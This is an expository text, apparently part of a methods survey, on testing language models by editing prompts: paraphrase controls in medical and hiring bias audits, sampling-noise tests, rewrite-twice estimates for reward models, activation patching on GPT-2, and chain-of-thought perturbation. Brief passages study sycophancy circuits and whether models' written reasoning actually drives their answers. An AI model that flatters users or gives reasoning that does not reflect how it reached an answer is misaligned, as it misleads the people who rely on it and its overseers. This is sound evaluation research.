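Even when an edit reliably changes an answer, the tester has to show that the intended part of the edit caused the change. Changing "he" to "she" in a medical question changes the patient's gender, but it also changes the tokens the model reads, and a model may react to new tokens regardless of their meaning. Yang and colleagues call this a compound treatment, a term from research on cause and effect in medicine, because the edit combines the attribute of interest with the particular words that express it.

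In the medical exam experiment described earlier, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and paraphrasing changed 14.1%, a difference of about seven questions out of 919. If gender had no more effect than paraphrasing, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 27% of the time (a p-value of 0.27). Without the paraphrases for comparison, a tester would probably have attributed all 137 changed answers to the gender swap.

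That comparison tested an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after paraphrasing, with a p-value of 0.038. The larger model was therefore somewhat sensitive to gender as well as to wording, but the difference was only 1.4 percentage points.

A more careful edit can't fully solve the problem, because a tester can only tell a language model a patient's gender in words. The tester can write "male patient", "Mr" or "he", and each may affect the model differently. The effect of gender on the answer therefore has no single correct value. Yang and colleagues propose asking instead whether changing the gender changes the output more than a harmless rewording does, a narrower question that has a single answer.

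### Matching the paraphrase to the edit

Their paraphrase control works as follows.

1. Make the intended edit, such as a gender swap, and calculate the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original text, keeping the meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the tested model on the original, the edited text and the paraphrase.
4. For each prompt, measure how far the output moves from the original under the edit and under the paraphrase.
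5. Subtract the second distance from the first, and test whether the average difference over all prompts is above zero.

One of the texts is a 58-token Reddit post from a woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes. Swapping her gender changes one token, so the paraphrase also changes one, turning "a somewhat intense ache" into "a fairly intense ache".

The paraphrase and the gender swap have to change the same share of tokens because larger paraphrases change more answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of changed tokens from 5% to 60%, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% on whether patients could look after themselves at home, and from 5% to 13% on whether they should see a clinician. A paraphrase that changes far more tokens than the gender swap could therefore hide a real effect of gender, while one that changes far fewer could make an ordinary reaction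 to wording look like bias.

GPT-5.2 wrote the paraphrases and had up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If it failed, the researchers kept the closest attempt that didn't exceed the target. As a simpler control, they also added an irrelevant sentence to the start of the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

### Measuring changes that don't alter the answer

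To detect changes that the flip rate misses, Yang and colleagues use the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Their main measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the original probabilities P and the new probabilities Q with their average M:

JSD = ½ Σ P × log₂(P / M) + ½ Σ Q × log₂(Q / M)

The JSD is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if no answer has a probability above 0 in both. The table shows two changes to the probability of "yes" in a yes-or-no question.

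| Probability of "yes" | Does the answer change? | JSD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 falls to 0.85 | No | 0.021 |
| 0.52 falls to 0.48 | Yes | 0.001 |

The flip rate ignores the first change and counts the second, although the first is about 18 times as large by JSD.

Each prompt has one JSD for the edit and one for the paraphrase. A paired t-test divides the average difference between the two by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose 100 prompts have an average difference of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.030. The standard error is 0.003, so t is 1.67 and the one-sided p-value is just under 0.05.

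That would usually count as significant, but not if the tester ran 12 such tests, because one of them could easily reach 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that lowers it to about 0.004, so the result is no longer significant.

The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so there are no separate values for a t-test. Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead. They draw a new sample of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the gap in flip rate between the edit and the paraphrase. They do this at least 1,000 times, and the p-value is the share of samples in which the edit's flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's.

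### Testing for a direction

JSD measures how much the output changed but not which way. If a tester suspects that a model favours men for a certain job, regression can estimate the direction as well as the size of the effect:

Δ = β × d + error

Here d is +1 if the edit makes a person female and −1 if it makes the person male. Δ is the score after the gender swap minus the score after the paraphrase, and β is the effect of the swap. Suppose the score is the log-odds that someone is a professor, and there are equal numbers of swaps in each direction. If making men female lowers the score by 0.7 on average and making women male raises it by 0.3, then β is −0.5. If the swaps only scattered the scores at random, β would be close to zero.

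### Checking that the control works

A control could be so strict that no real effect would pass it. To check whether theirs was, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the model "Is this patient male?". The answer changed for 87% of the texts with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 96% with the 70-billion-parameter one. Those rates were 84 and 96 percentage points higher than for paraphrases, and the differences were significant on all five of their measures.

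They also tried adding one year to the patient's age, which should make no difference to that question. On the smaller model, four measures showed no significant effect and the fifth had a p-value of 0.046. One result just below 0.05 among five tests isn't surprising.

These checks use a very large effect and an effect of about zero, so they don't show how well the method detects effects in between. To test this, the researchers simulated effects of known size. JSD detected moderate effects reliably, while the flip rate and the other measures based only on the final answers detected them little more often than chance. When there was no effect, the tests gave false alarms 4.3% of the time on average, close to the intended 5%.

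### The MedPerturb dispute

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reported that edits to gender and writing style affect language models' medical decisions more than people's. Llama-3-8B rewrote each of 100 patient messages and case summaries in four ways: swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, making the patient sound unsure, or adding colourful language such as "wow" and "really". Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician, and needed a test or referral.

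The claim is based on mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the answers to the edited texts from the answers to the original ones. It was higher for the students than for the models in nearly every comparison, which Gourabathina and colleagues interpret as a sign that the students' decisions were more stable.

But mutual information also depends on how evenly the answers are split. Suppose a student recommends managing at home in 50 of 100 cases, and an edit changes five answers in each direction. The mutual information is 0.53 bits. For a model that recommends it in only one case, the mutual information is 0.08 bits, even though its answers never change. The models in the study almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so part of their lower mutual information may come from how unevenly their answers were split.

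Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison of original and edited texts for two Llama models, with a matched paraphrase for each edit. Four edits, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction, all for colourful language on the smaller model. The largest effect was on the question about managing at home, where the flip rate was 17 percentage points higher for colourful language than for the paraphrases. Neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

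The control was less precise for the style edits. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target. When an edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, as the style edits almost always did, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came that close, and the rest fell short by an average of 27 points. In the sneezing post, adding colourful language took 222 token changes, nearly four times the number of tokens in the original, and the best paraphrase made only 142. Paraphrases that change too little make it easier for an edit to look significant, so the results for colourful language are less secure than one would conclude from the number of significant tests. But half of the colourful edits had paraphrases that made at least 97% of the required changes, and Yang and colleagues doubt that the shortfall explains the effect.

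Paraphrases can also change the meaning, which can hide real effects of an edit. The long paraphrase of the sneezing post ends with the question "should I be worried or consider this urgent?", while the poster originally asked only whether to worry. Mentioning urgency could affect a decision about whether the patient needs to see someone. If the paraphrases change the medical picture, an edit has to produce a larger effect to exceed theirs.

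The reanalysis weakens the claim that the models respond to gender as such, but it can't show whether they are less stable than people, because no clinicians read the paraphrases. A model that changes its answers after any rewording would be less stable than a clinician after a gender swap, even if it had no particular sensitivity to gender, and that instability would still be a problem for a hospital.

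### The claim restated with more data

*Sense and Sensitivity* restated the claim in September 2026, four months after the reanalysis. MedPerturb's lead author wrote it with several colleagues. The study uses 6,232 versions of medical cases, five models, and ten physicians in place of the students. It measures accuracy against the majority view of three physicians on the original case, which avoids the problem with mutual information.

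Gender edits lowered the physicians' accuracy by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of the three decisions. They lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 2.2 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.4 for GPT-4o, 10.4 for Qwen2.5-32B and 15.0 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The first two drops are close to the physicians', so whether a model is more sensitive to gender than the physicians depends heavily on the model.

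*Sense and Sensitivity* addresses the possibility that its edits changed something medically relevant. It repeats the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority decision was the same before and after the edit. Averaged over all four kinds of edit, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek's by 14.2. The paper doesn't cite Yang and colleagues, and none of its versions of a case is a neutral paraphrase.

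This is good evidence that some models change their decisions when physicians see no reason to. The physicians' stability is less informative, because the researchers had removed the cases where the physicians' majority decision changed. The check also can't show whether the change in gender or the change in wording caused the effect. If DeepSeek lost as much accuracy after a paraphrase of the same size, the problem would be general instability, and training the model to treat men and women alike might not fix it.

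### Gender bias in biographies

Yang and colleagues did find a clear effect of gender in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of biographies. They gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses, asked for each person's profession, and measured the log-odds of "professor" against "nurse". Changing a man's biography to a woman's lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 compared with the paraphrase, and the reverse change raised them by as much. The effect was −0.52 for the 8-billion-parameter model and −0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

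If the probability of "professor" is 50%, a fall of 0.5 in the log-odds lowers it to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of about 15 to 20, so the probability was usually close to 0% or 100%, and a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher for the gender swap than for paraphrasing. A tester who looked only at the flip rate could reasonably have concluded that the model was practically unbiased.

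The result also shows that a sample of 100 texts can rule out little. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the JSD test on 4,472 biographies had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵, or a t of about 8. Since t grows with the square root of the sample size, the same effect in 100 texts would give a t of about 1.2. The corrected threshold in the MedPerturb reanalysis was about 2.6, so the JSD test would probably not have detected a gender effect in the medical texts as strong as the one in the biographies. Regression would have been more likely to detect it, but the reanalysis didn't include it.

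### Discrimination in yes-or-no decisions

DiscrimEval, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, contains scenarios in which a model recommends for or against a person in a high-stakes decision. Yang and colleagues used 70 of them to compare a white 60-year-old man with 14 profiles that each changed his gender, race or age. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, and describing him as 100 years old lowered them by 0.72. Tamkin and colleagues found similar patterns in Claude 2.0. But none of the changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase on either Llama model, by any of the five measures.

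This doesn't show that the models treat the groups equally, because the measures ignore direction. Suppose changing the race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while paraphrasing raises them by 1 in half the scenarios and lowers them by 1 in the other half. The two kinds of edit move the output by about the same amount, so JSD could show no difference between them. But the effects of paraphrasing average to zero, while changing the race favours one group every time. A tester would need to compare the signed changes in log-odds to tell whether DiscrimEval contains such a pattern.

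The effects of paraphrasing don't always cancel out, though. Yang and colleagues examined Q-Pain, a set of 50 cases about pain treatment where earlier researchers had found racial disparities in the responses of an old model, GPT-2 Large. Five of 28 comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in how likely the model was to refuse treatment. In four of those five, paraphrasing one group's cases without changing the group also significantly changed the probability of refusal. Researchers therefore need a paraphrase control even when they measure a signed effect.

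Two significant effects can differ in size or direction, so this overlap doesn't prove that wording caused the racial differences. The researchers also used regressions to compare Black and Asian men directly with white men, and found no significant disadvantage relative to the paraphrases in GPT-2 Large or two Qwen3 models. But those regressions covered none of the five pairs that had shown a difference.

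### Sampling noise is a separate problem

A tester also has to rule out random variation between replies to the same prompt. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test that needs only the replies, so it works for free text and for models that don't reveal their probabilities.

The tester samples the same number of replies to the original and the edited prompt, for example 20 each, and converts them to vectors with an embedding model. The tester then calculates one set of cosine similarities between pairs of replies to the original prompt, and another between replies to the original prompt and replies to the edited one. If the edit has no effect, the two sets should have similar distributions. The test statistic is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between these distributions.

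To see how large this number would be by chance, the tester mixes all 40 replies, divides them at random into two groups of 20 and calculates it again. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a JSD at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

A small p-value is evidence that the edited prompt produces different replies, but not that the intended change caused the difference, because a paraphrase can also produce different replies. Yang and colleagues ran a similar shuffling test on the MedPerturb texts, with ten replies per prompt. They tested 24 combinations of four edits, three questions and two models. In 14 of them, the edit changed the answers by significantly more than sampling noise, but 12 of those 14 showed no significant effect when compared with paraphrases.

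The choice of control accounts for only part of that reduction. The shuffling test used sampled answers, while the comparison with paraphrases used probabilities or a majority of three answers, and the researchers didn't try to separate the effects of these differences. Even so, a tester who controls only for sampling noise is likely to report many effects that a paraphrase could have produced.

Collecting more replies makes this worse. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked Llama-3-8B "RA Fisher was a statistician. Was he great?" and a version that began "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 replies to each, the model said "yes" 87.0% of the time to the first and 94.8% to the second. An ordinary test concludes with near certainty that the two prompts produce different answers, which is correct but of no interest to most users. (One caption gives the second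 question as "Was he a great man?", so the dots may not have been the only difference.)

They propose comparing an edited prompt with a whole set of rewordings. If p̂′ is the share of "yes" replies to the edited prompt and p̂ⱼ is the share for rewording j, the test statistic is

T = smallest value of |p̂ⱼ − p̂′| over all the rewordings

The test reports an effect only if T exceeds a threshold ε. Suppose three rewordings get 87%, 91% and 95%. An edited prompt that gets 93% is two percentage points from the nearest rewording, so it wouldn't count as different, while one that gets 60% is 27 points away.

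This method can test a single prompt, whereas the paraphrase control of Yang and colleagues finds an average effect over many prompts, but it needs many replies. Estimates are noisy when each rewording has few replies, and adding rewordings makes it more likely that one lands near the edited prompt by chance and hides a real effect. Acharyya and colleagues therefore choose the number of rewordings, the number of replies and the threshold together, within a fixed budget. Their analysis covers only yes-or-no answers.

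Other studies from 2026 also measure the variation between repeated runs. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changes one detail, such as gender or education, in the profiles of simulated survey respondents. It divides the average shift in their answers by the standard deviation of the shifts, and estimates that run-to-run noise alone produces values of about 0.09 with 100 respondents. This is close to the value expected by chance (about 0.08), so 0.09 is a sensible minimum for an effect, but it doesn't account for variation caused by wording.

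Besides changing a patient's gender, *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, swaps names within the same gender and race, such as "Keisha" for "Aaliyah". These name swaps could serve as a control. If changing both name and gender affects the triage decision no more than changing the name alone, the gender change probably didn't cause the effect. A name swap is easier to match to the gender edit than a paraphrase is, and it can't alter the symptoms.

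### Rewriting a text twice

A tester can rewrite the text and then rewrite it back to cancel the side effects of a language model's edits. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* to find out what reward models score highly.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a reward model prefers positive film reviews, and has GPT-4o rewrite negative reviews as positive ones. GPT-4o also tends to correct typing errors, so if the positive version gets a higher grade, the cause could be the sentiment or the spelling. For a fairer comparison, the tester can have GPT-4o make the positive version negative again and compare those two versions, since neither has typing errors.

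Let R(y) be the reward model's grade for text y. Re(y, 1) is a rewrite that gives the text the attribute, and Re(y, 0) is a rewrite that removes it. For a text that starts with the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a text that starts without it, the effect is

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases, δ is the grade of a rewrite with the attribute minus the grade of a rewrite without it. The estimated effect of the attribute is the average of δ over all the texts.

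To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that start with one. The table gives the reward model's grades for two of their examples.

| Original review | Original grade | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
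| Starts with a vowel, has typing errors | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added errors | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

With one rewrite, starting with a vowel appears to lower the grade by an average of 1.0. With two, the estimated average effect is only −0.05. Similarly, as the researchers added more typing errors in the full experiment, the estimate from one rewrite moved further below zero, while the estimate from two stayed near zero.

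They also tested whether the length of a review affects a sentiment classifier's scores, which it shouldn't. They selected sets of 9,374 reviews, with positive reviews increasingly likely to be long from one set to the next. Comparing the scores of long and short reviews gave a large false effect. Using one rewrite gave an estimate near zero that drifted downwards as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger, while using two kept the estimate near zero throughout. The second rewrite made much less difference here than in the test with typing errors.

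Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This holds for typing errors if GPT-4o corrects them equally often in both directions. But if it makes reviews longer when it makes them positive and shorter when it makes them negative, the difference in length remains in the comparison. The second assumption is that side effects add the same amount to the grade whether or not the text has the attribute. This would fail if, for example, the reward model lowered the grade for typing errors only in positive reviews.

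For several leading reward models, the method estimated much smaller effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and larger effects of sentiment, than a simple comparison of texts with and without each attribute. Some of the apparent preference for long responses may therefore come from other qualities of the long responses in the data. The designers of one reward model had tried to reduce the length preference of an earlier one, and the new estimates suggest they achieved less than the simple comparison implied. Nobody knows the true effects in these models, so the evidence for the smaller estimates comes from the tests with typing errors and review length.

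Rewriting twice can't replace a paraphrase control for a simple gender swap. Changing "he" to "she" and back restores the original text exactly, so the second rewrite adds no information, and the measured effect still includes the model's response to the new tokens. The method is more useful for attributes such as tone, which usually can't be changed without rewriting much of the text. GPT-5.2 also had trouble producing paraphrases of the right size for these edits.

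## Tracing a replaced word through the model's internal layers

A replacement test can show that a word affects a model's output, but not which parts of the model carry the effect. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for those parts with activation patching, which copies part of the model's calculation on one prompt into its calculation on another.

A GPT-type model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer calculates new lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. It has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. GPT-2 small, which many of these studies use, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

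### Copying an activation from one run to another

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe a procedure with three runs.

1. Run the model on the original prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on the perturbed prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the perturbed prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one. The later layers then calculate their results from the copied numbers.

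If the third run brings back the answer "Paris", the copied activation carries information that matters to the answer. The tester repeats the third run for each component of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference (LD). A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The recovery score is

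recovery = (LD patched − LD perturbed) / (LD original − LD perturbed)

Suppose the logit difference is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the perturbed prompt and 2 after patching. The recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. "Rome" is about 55 times as likely as "Paris" before patching, and "Paris" is about 7 times as likely as "Rome" afterwards. A recovery of 0 means the copied activation had no effect, and a negative recovery means it pushed the output further from the original answer.

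The score is unreliable when the two prompts give similar outputs. If the outputs differ by only 0.1, a trivial change of 0.05 looks like recovering half the difference. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which examines how models count letters, therefore uses only prompt pairs that differ by more than 0.5 on its measure.

A tester can also copy activations the other way, from the perturbed run into the original one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying an original activation into the perturbed run tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, while copying a perturbed activation into the original run tests whether the answer depends on the activation it replaces. Suppose either of two heads can supply the information the model needs, like the two warning signs in the triage note. Replacing one head's activation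 in the original run changes nothing, so neither head looks important, but restoring either one in the perturbed run brings the answer back. If the model needs both heads, replacing one in the original run changes the answer, and restoring only one in the perturbed run has no effect.

### Why the prompts have to match

The procedure copies an activation to the same position in the other prompt, so both prompts usually need the same number of tokens. If the substitute is one token longer than the original, every later word shifts by one position, and the tester would copy one word's activation over a different word's.

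This restriction matters because many words split into several tokens. *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching* (2026) compares "near", which is one token, with distances such as "five miles", which take at least two. To match the lengths, the researchers tried padding the shorter prompt and adding words, as in "geographically near". *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) limits its patching experiments to replaced and misspelled words, because deleting words or inserting distracting ones changes the token count.

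*What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, replaced real names with invented variants. It kept a set of prompts only if all four versions had the same length, which left 168 sets. In the medical model Meditron3, the effect of patching peaked at the last token of the name in layer 4 (0.18) and at the last token of the prompt in layer 25 (0.27). This suggests that the model processes the name early and later moves the result to the position where it produces its answer. The second peak is less informative because activations that close to the output already largely contain the answer.

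The substitute should also change only the fact under study, because patching traces every difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, "The Colosseum is in", replacing "Colosseum" with "Louvre" traces the landmark, while translating the sentence into Italian traces the language. Patching does not reveal how the model processes information that the prompts share. If "Joe Biden" replaces "Angela Merkel" in "Angela Merkel is the leader of", patching can find components that distinguish the two people, but it will miss a component that only registers that the answer should be a country.

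### What each change to Mary and John isolates

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Every name was a single token, so the researchers could swap names without shifting the positions of the other tokens.

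They identified 26 attention heads that are mainly responsible for the model's prediction of "Mary". Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) use this information to reduce the attention that later heads give to "John". Name mover heads then copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

The S-inhibition heads could pass on either the repeated name or the position where it first appears. To distinguish these possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences, copied those heads' outputs into its run on the original sentence, and measured the preference for "Mary" over "John". The names below are examples of each kind of change, and the figures are averages over many sentences.

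| Names in the altered sentence | Repeated name | Where it first appears | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | John | second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

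The simplest edit (last row) changes the second "John" to "Mary". It reverses the model's preference, but it changes both the repeated name and its position, so it can't show which matters. The edits in the third and fourth rows change only one of these at a time. Changing only the name lowers the logit difference by 1.78, while changing only the position lowers it by 4.54.

Wang and colleagues summarize the table as

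logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where each variable is 1 for the original value and −1 for the reversed one, and an unrelated name counts as 0. The position therefore has more than twice the effect of the name.

They also predicted that, if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" would cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model rated "John" more likely than "Mary" from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause.

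The account is still incomplete. When the researchers disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. A tester who disabled these heads one at a time could easily underestimate their importance.

### Replaced words compared with random noise

Instead of looking for a matching word, a tester can add random noise to the embeddings of the original word. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Space Needle is in. They scaled the noise to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, which lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 statements. Restoring a single layer-15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution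 there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, so they concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall the facts.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with replaced words on five tasks: recalling facts, the Mary and John task, completing a range of years, completing the documentation of Python functions, and arithmetic. For the facts, they used 145 pairs of prompts that had equal length but different answers. When they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. Replaced words produced no clear peak, and the highest value with noise was two to five times the highest value with replaced words.

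For the Mary and John task, they used 500 prompts and either added noise to the second "John" or changed it to "Mary". They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows how many heads from Wang and colleagues' main groups each method found when the measure was the probability of the right name.

| Group of heads | Heads in the group | Found with a replaced word | Found with noise |
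|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Negative name mover (lowers the right name's score) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| S-inhibition | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Duplicate token | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Induction (also detects repetition) | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but the sets differed. The methods disagreed less when the metric was logit difference, with matching counts in at least four of the five groups. Measuring probability can also hide components that lower the right answer's score. After the swap to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03, so patching could lower it only slightly.

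In the task with years, the prompt was a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", and 45 was replaced with 01. When effects were measured by probability, replacing the year identified three heads that raised the chance of a later year, all known from earlier studies. Adding noise identified seven, only two of which were among those three. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the peak, however. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the peak was up to four times sharper with replaced numbers than with noise.

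Zhang and Nanda suspect, on evidence they call tentative, that noise disrupts the model because it makes the input out-of-distribution. In the original Mary and John sentences, the name mover heads gave "Mary" an average of 58% of their attention. After the word swap, they attended just as selectively to the other name. After noise, they split their attention, with 26% on "Mary" and 21% on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after the word swap (a score of 1.04) but only half of it after noise (0.49).

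The gap on factual recall may have another cause. Noise removes almost all information about the subject, while the replacement "Colosseum" still names a famous landmark in a European capital. A component that only identifies the subject as a landmark could therefore matter in the noise test but not in the replacement test, and both results would be correct. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the noise results are illusory.

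Even with ordinary words, the choice of replacement determines which heads the test finds. Replacing "Mary" and the first "John" with unrelated names, but keeping the second "John", revealed all three name mover heads and none of the S-inhibition heads. Changing only the second "John" revealed three of the four S-inhibition heads but missed two of the name movers. A tester therefore needs to try several replacements to find the whole mechanism. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words and using noise only when no suitable word has the right number of tokens.

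A later comparison, in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), was more favorable to noise. Noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text in six of ten test cases, but all the conclusions about the model's structure stayed the same when the researchers repeated their main measurements with neutral words.

### Generating matched pairs automatically

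Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, so newer studies generate them with programs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) creates logic problems, alters each one and keeps a pair only if both prompts have the same structure. The program allows ten attempts for every pair required. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies bracket errors in code, also requires the model to score the new answer above the original one after the prompt is perturbed. This removes edits that don't change the model's answer.

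The software package *CircuitKIT* (2026) offers ten types of edit. Users find the important components with edits that change the answer, such as swapping one named entity for another. They can then test whether the findings still hold after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase, that keeps the answer the same. The software issues a warning if a user tries to find components with a paraphrase, because the two prompts give the same answer and there is no difference to trace.

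Even when the prompts in each pair match in length, lengths may vary across the dataset, which makes it hard to average results by position. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) has a language model divide every prompt into the same series of labelled spans. The researchers discard divisions that break the required format but keep those that are in the right format but wrong, because they know of no general way to detect these automatically.

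### Whether the findings depend on the prompts

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) tested how much the comparison text matters in a related method, which looks for internal features that are more common on target prompts than on comparison prompts. The test used Gemma-2-2B, and the target prompts were multiple-choice questions that measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. When the comparison prompts were ordinary text from Wikipedia or the web, steering the model with the resulting circuit had no effect. The method couldn't separate sycophancy from the multiple-choice format, because the two sets of prompts differed in both.

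Even with matched pairs, the circuit found can depend on the prompt's wording. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) used pairs such as "The book on the table" and "The books on the table" to study how models choose between singular and plural verbs. They used a gradient-based approximation of patching to find a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. In GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

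A low overlap doesn't prove that the model performs the task in two different ways. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models continue a repeated sequence, so that "A B C D … A B C" leads to "D", and changed only how common the words were. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but each also worked on the other words. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most word groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

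Repeated searches with words of the same frequency also returned different circuits, so some of the variation came from the search itself. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to follow two separate rules, and the method detected the difference. But it could reliably detect only accuracy advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. A new template changes more than word frequency does, so the two groups that Wu, Tonin and Cevher found may reflect different computations. Running each group's circuit on the other group's prompts would test this better than counting shared connections.

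## Replacing sentences in a model's own reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a sentence of reasoning affects later text just as a sentence in the prompt does. A tester can therefore stop the model partway, replace a sentence and have it continue from the edited text. This works only with models that accept a partly written response.

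In a chain of thought, unlike in a prompt, the model writes each sentence after reading the earlier ones, so later sentences depend on earlier ones. Suppose a model writes "Twelve boxes of 8 make 96 eggs. Six broke, so 90 are left." The tester changes 96 to 86. If the tester keeps the second sentence, the model can still read "90 are left" and will probably answer 90. If the tester removes it and has the model continue from the edit, the model may subtract 6 from 86 and answer 80, or it may notice the mistake and answer 90. Keeping the later text measures the edited sentence's direct effect on the answer, while having the model rewrite it also includes the effects that pass through later sentences.

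The substitute can be a placeholder such as "...", a sentence written by a person or another model, or a sentence resampled from the tested model. To resample, the tester cuts the text just before the original sentence and has the model continue from there. The new sentence fits the context, but the tester can't choose its content, and the sentence may only paraphrase the original.

### Inserted mistakes, filler and paraphrases

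In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut the model's reasoning short, inserted a mistake, reworded the beginning, or replaced the whole chain with ellipses. After a mistake or a rewording, the model wrote the rest of the chain again. In the paper's example, the model computes 5! by writing 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120. Changing 120 to 100 changes the final answer to 100, while replacing the multiplication signs with "times" leaves it at 120.

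We would expect both results from a model that uses its reasoning. If the answer had stayed at 120 after the mistake, the model might have settled on it without using the written steps. If the rewording had changed the answer, the model might have been relying on exact wording instead of meaning.

Lanham and colleagues found that neither the extra computation nor the particular phrasing seemed to explain why reasoning improved accuracy. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied widely between tasks. It depended most on AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of reasoning questions, possibly because the models had trouble answering these without writing out the steps. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

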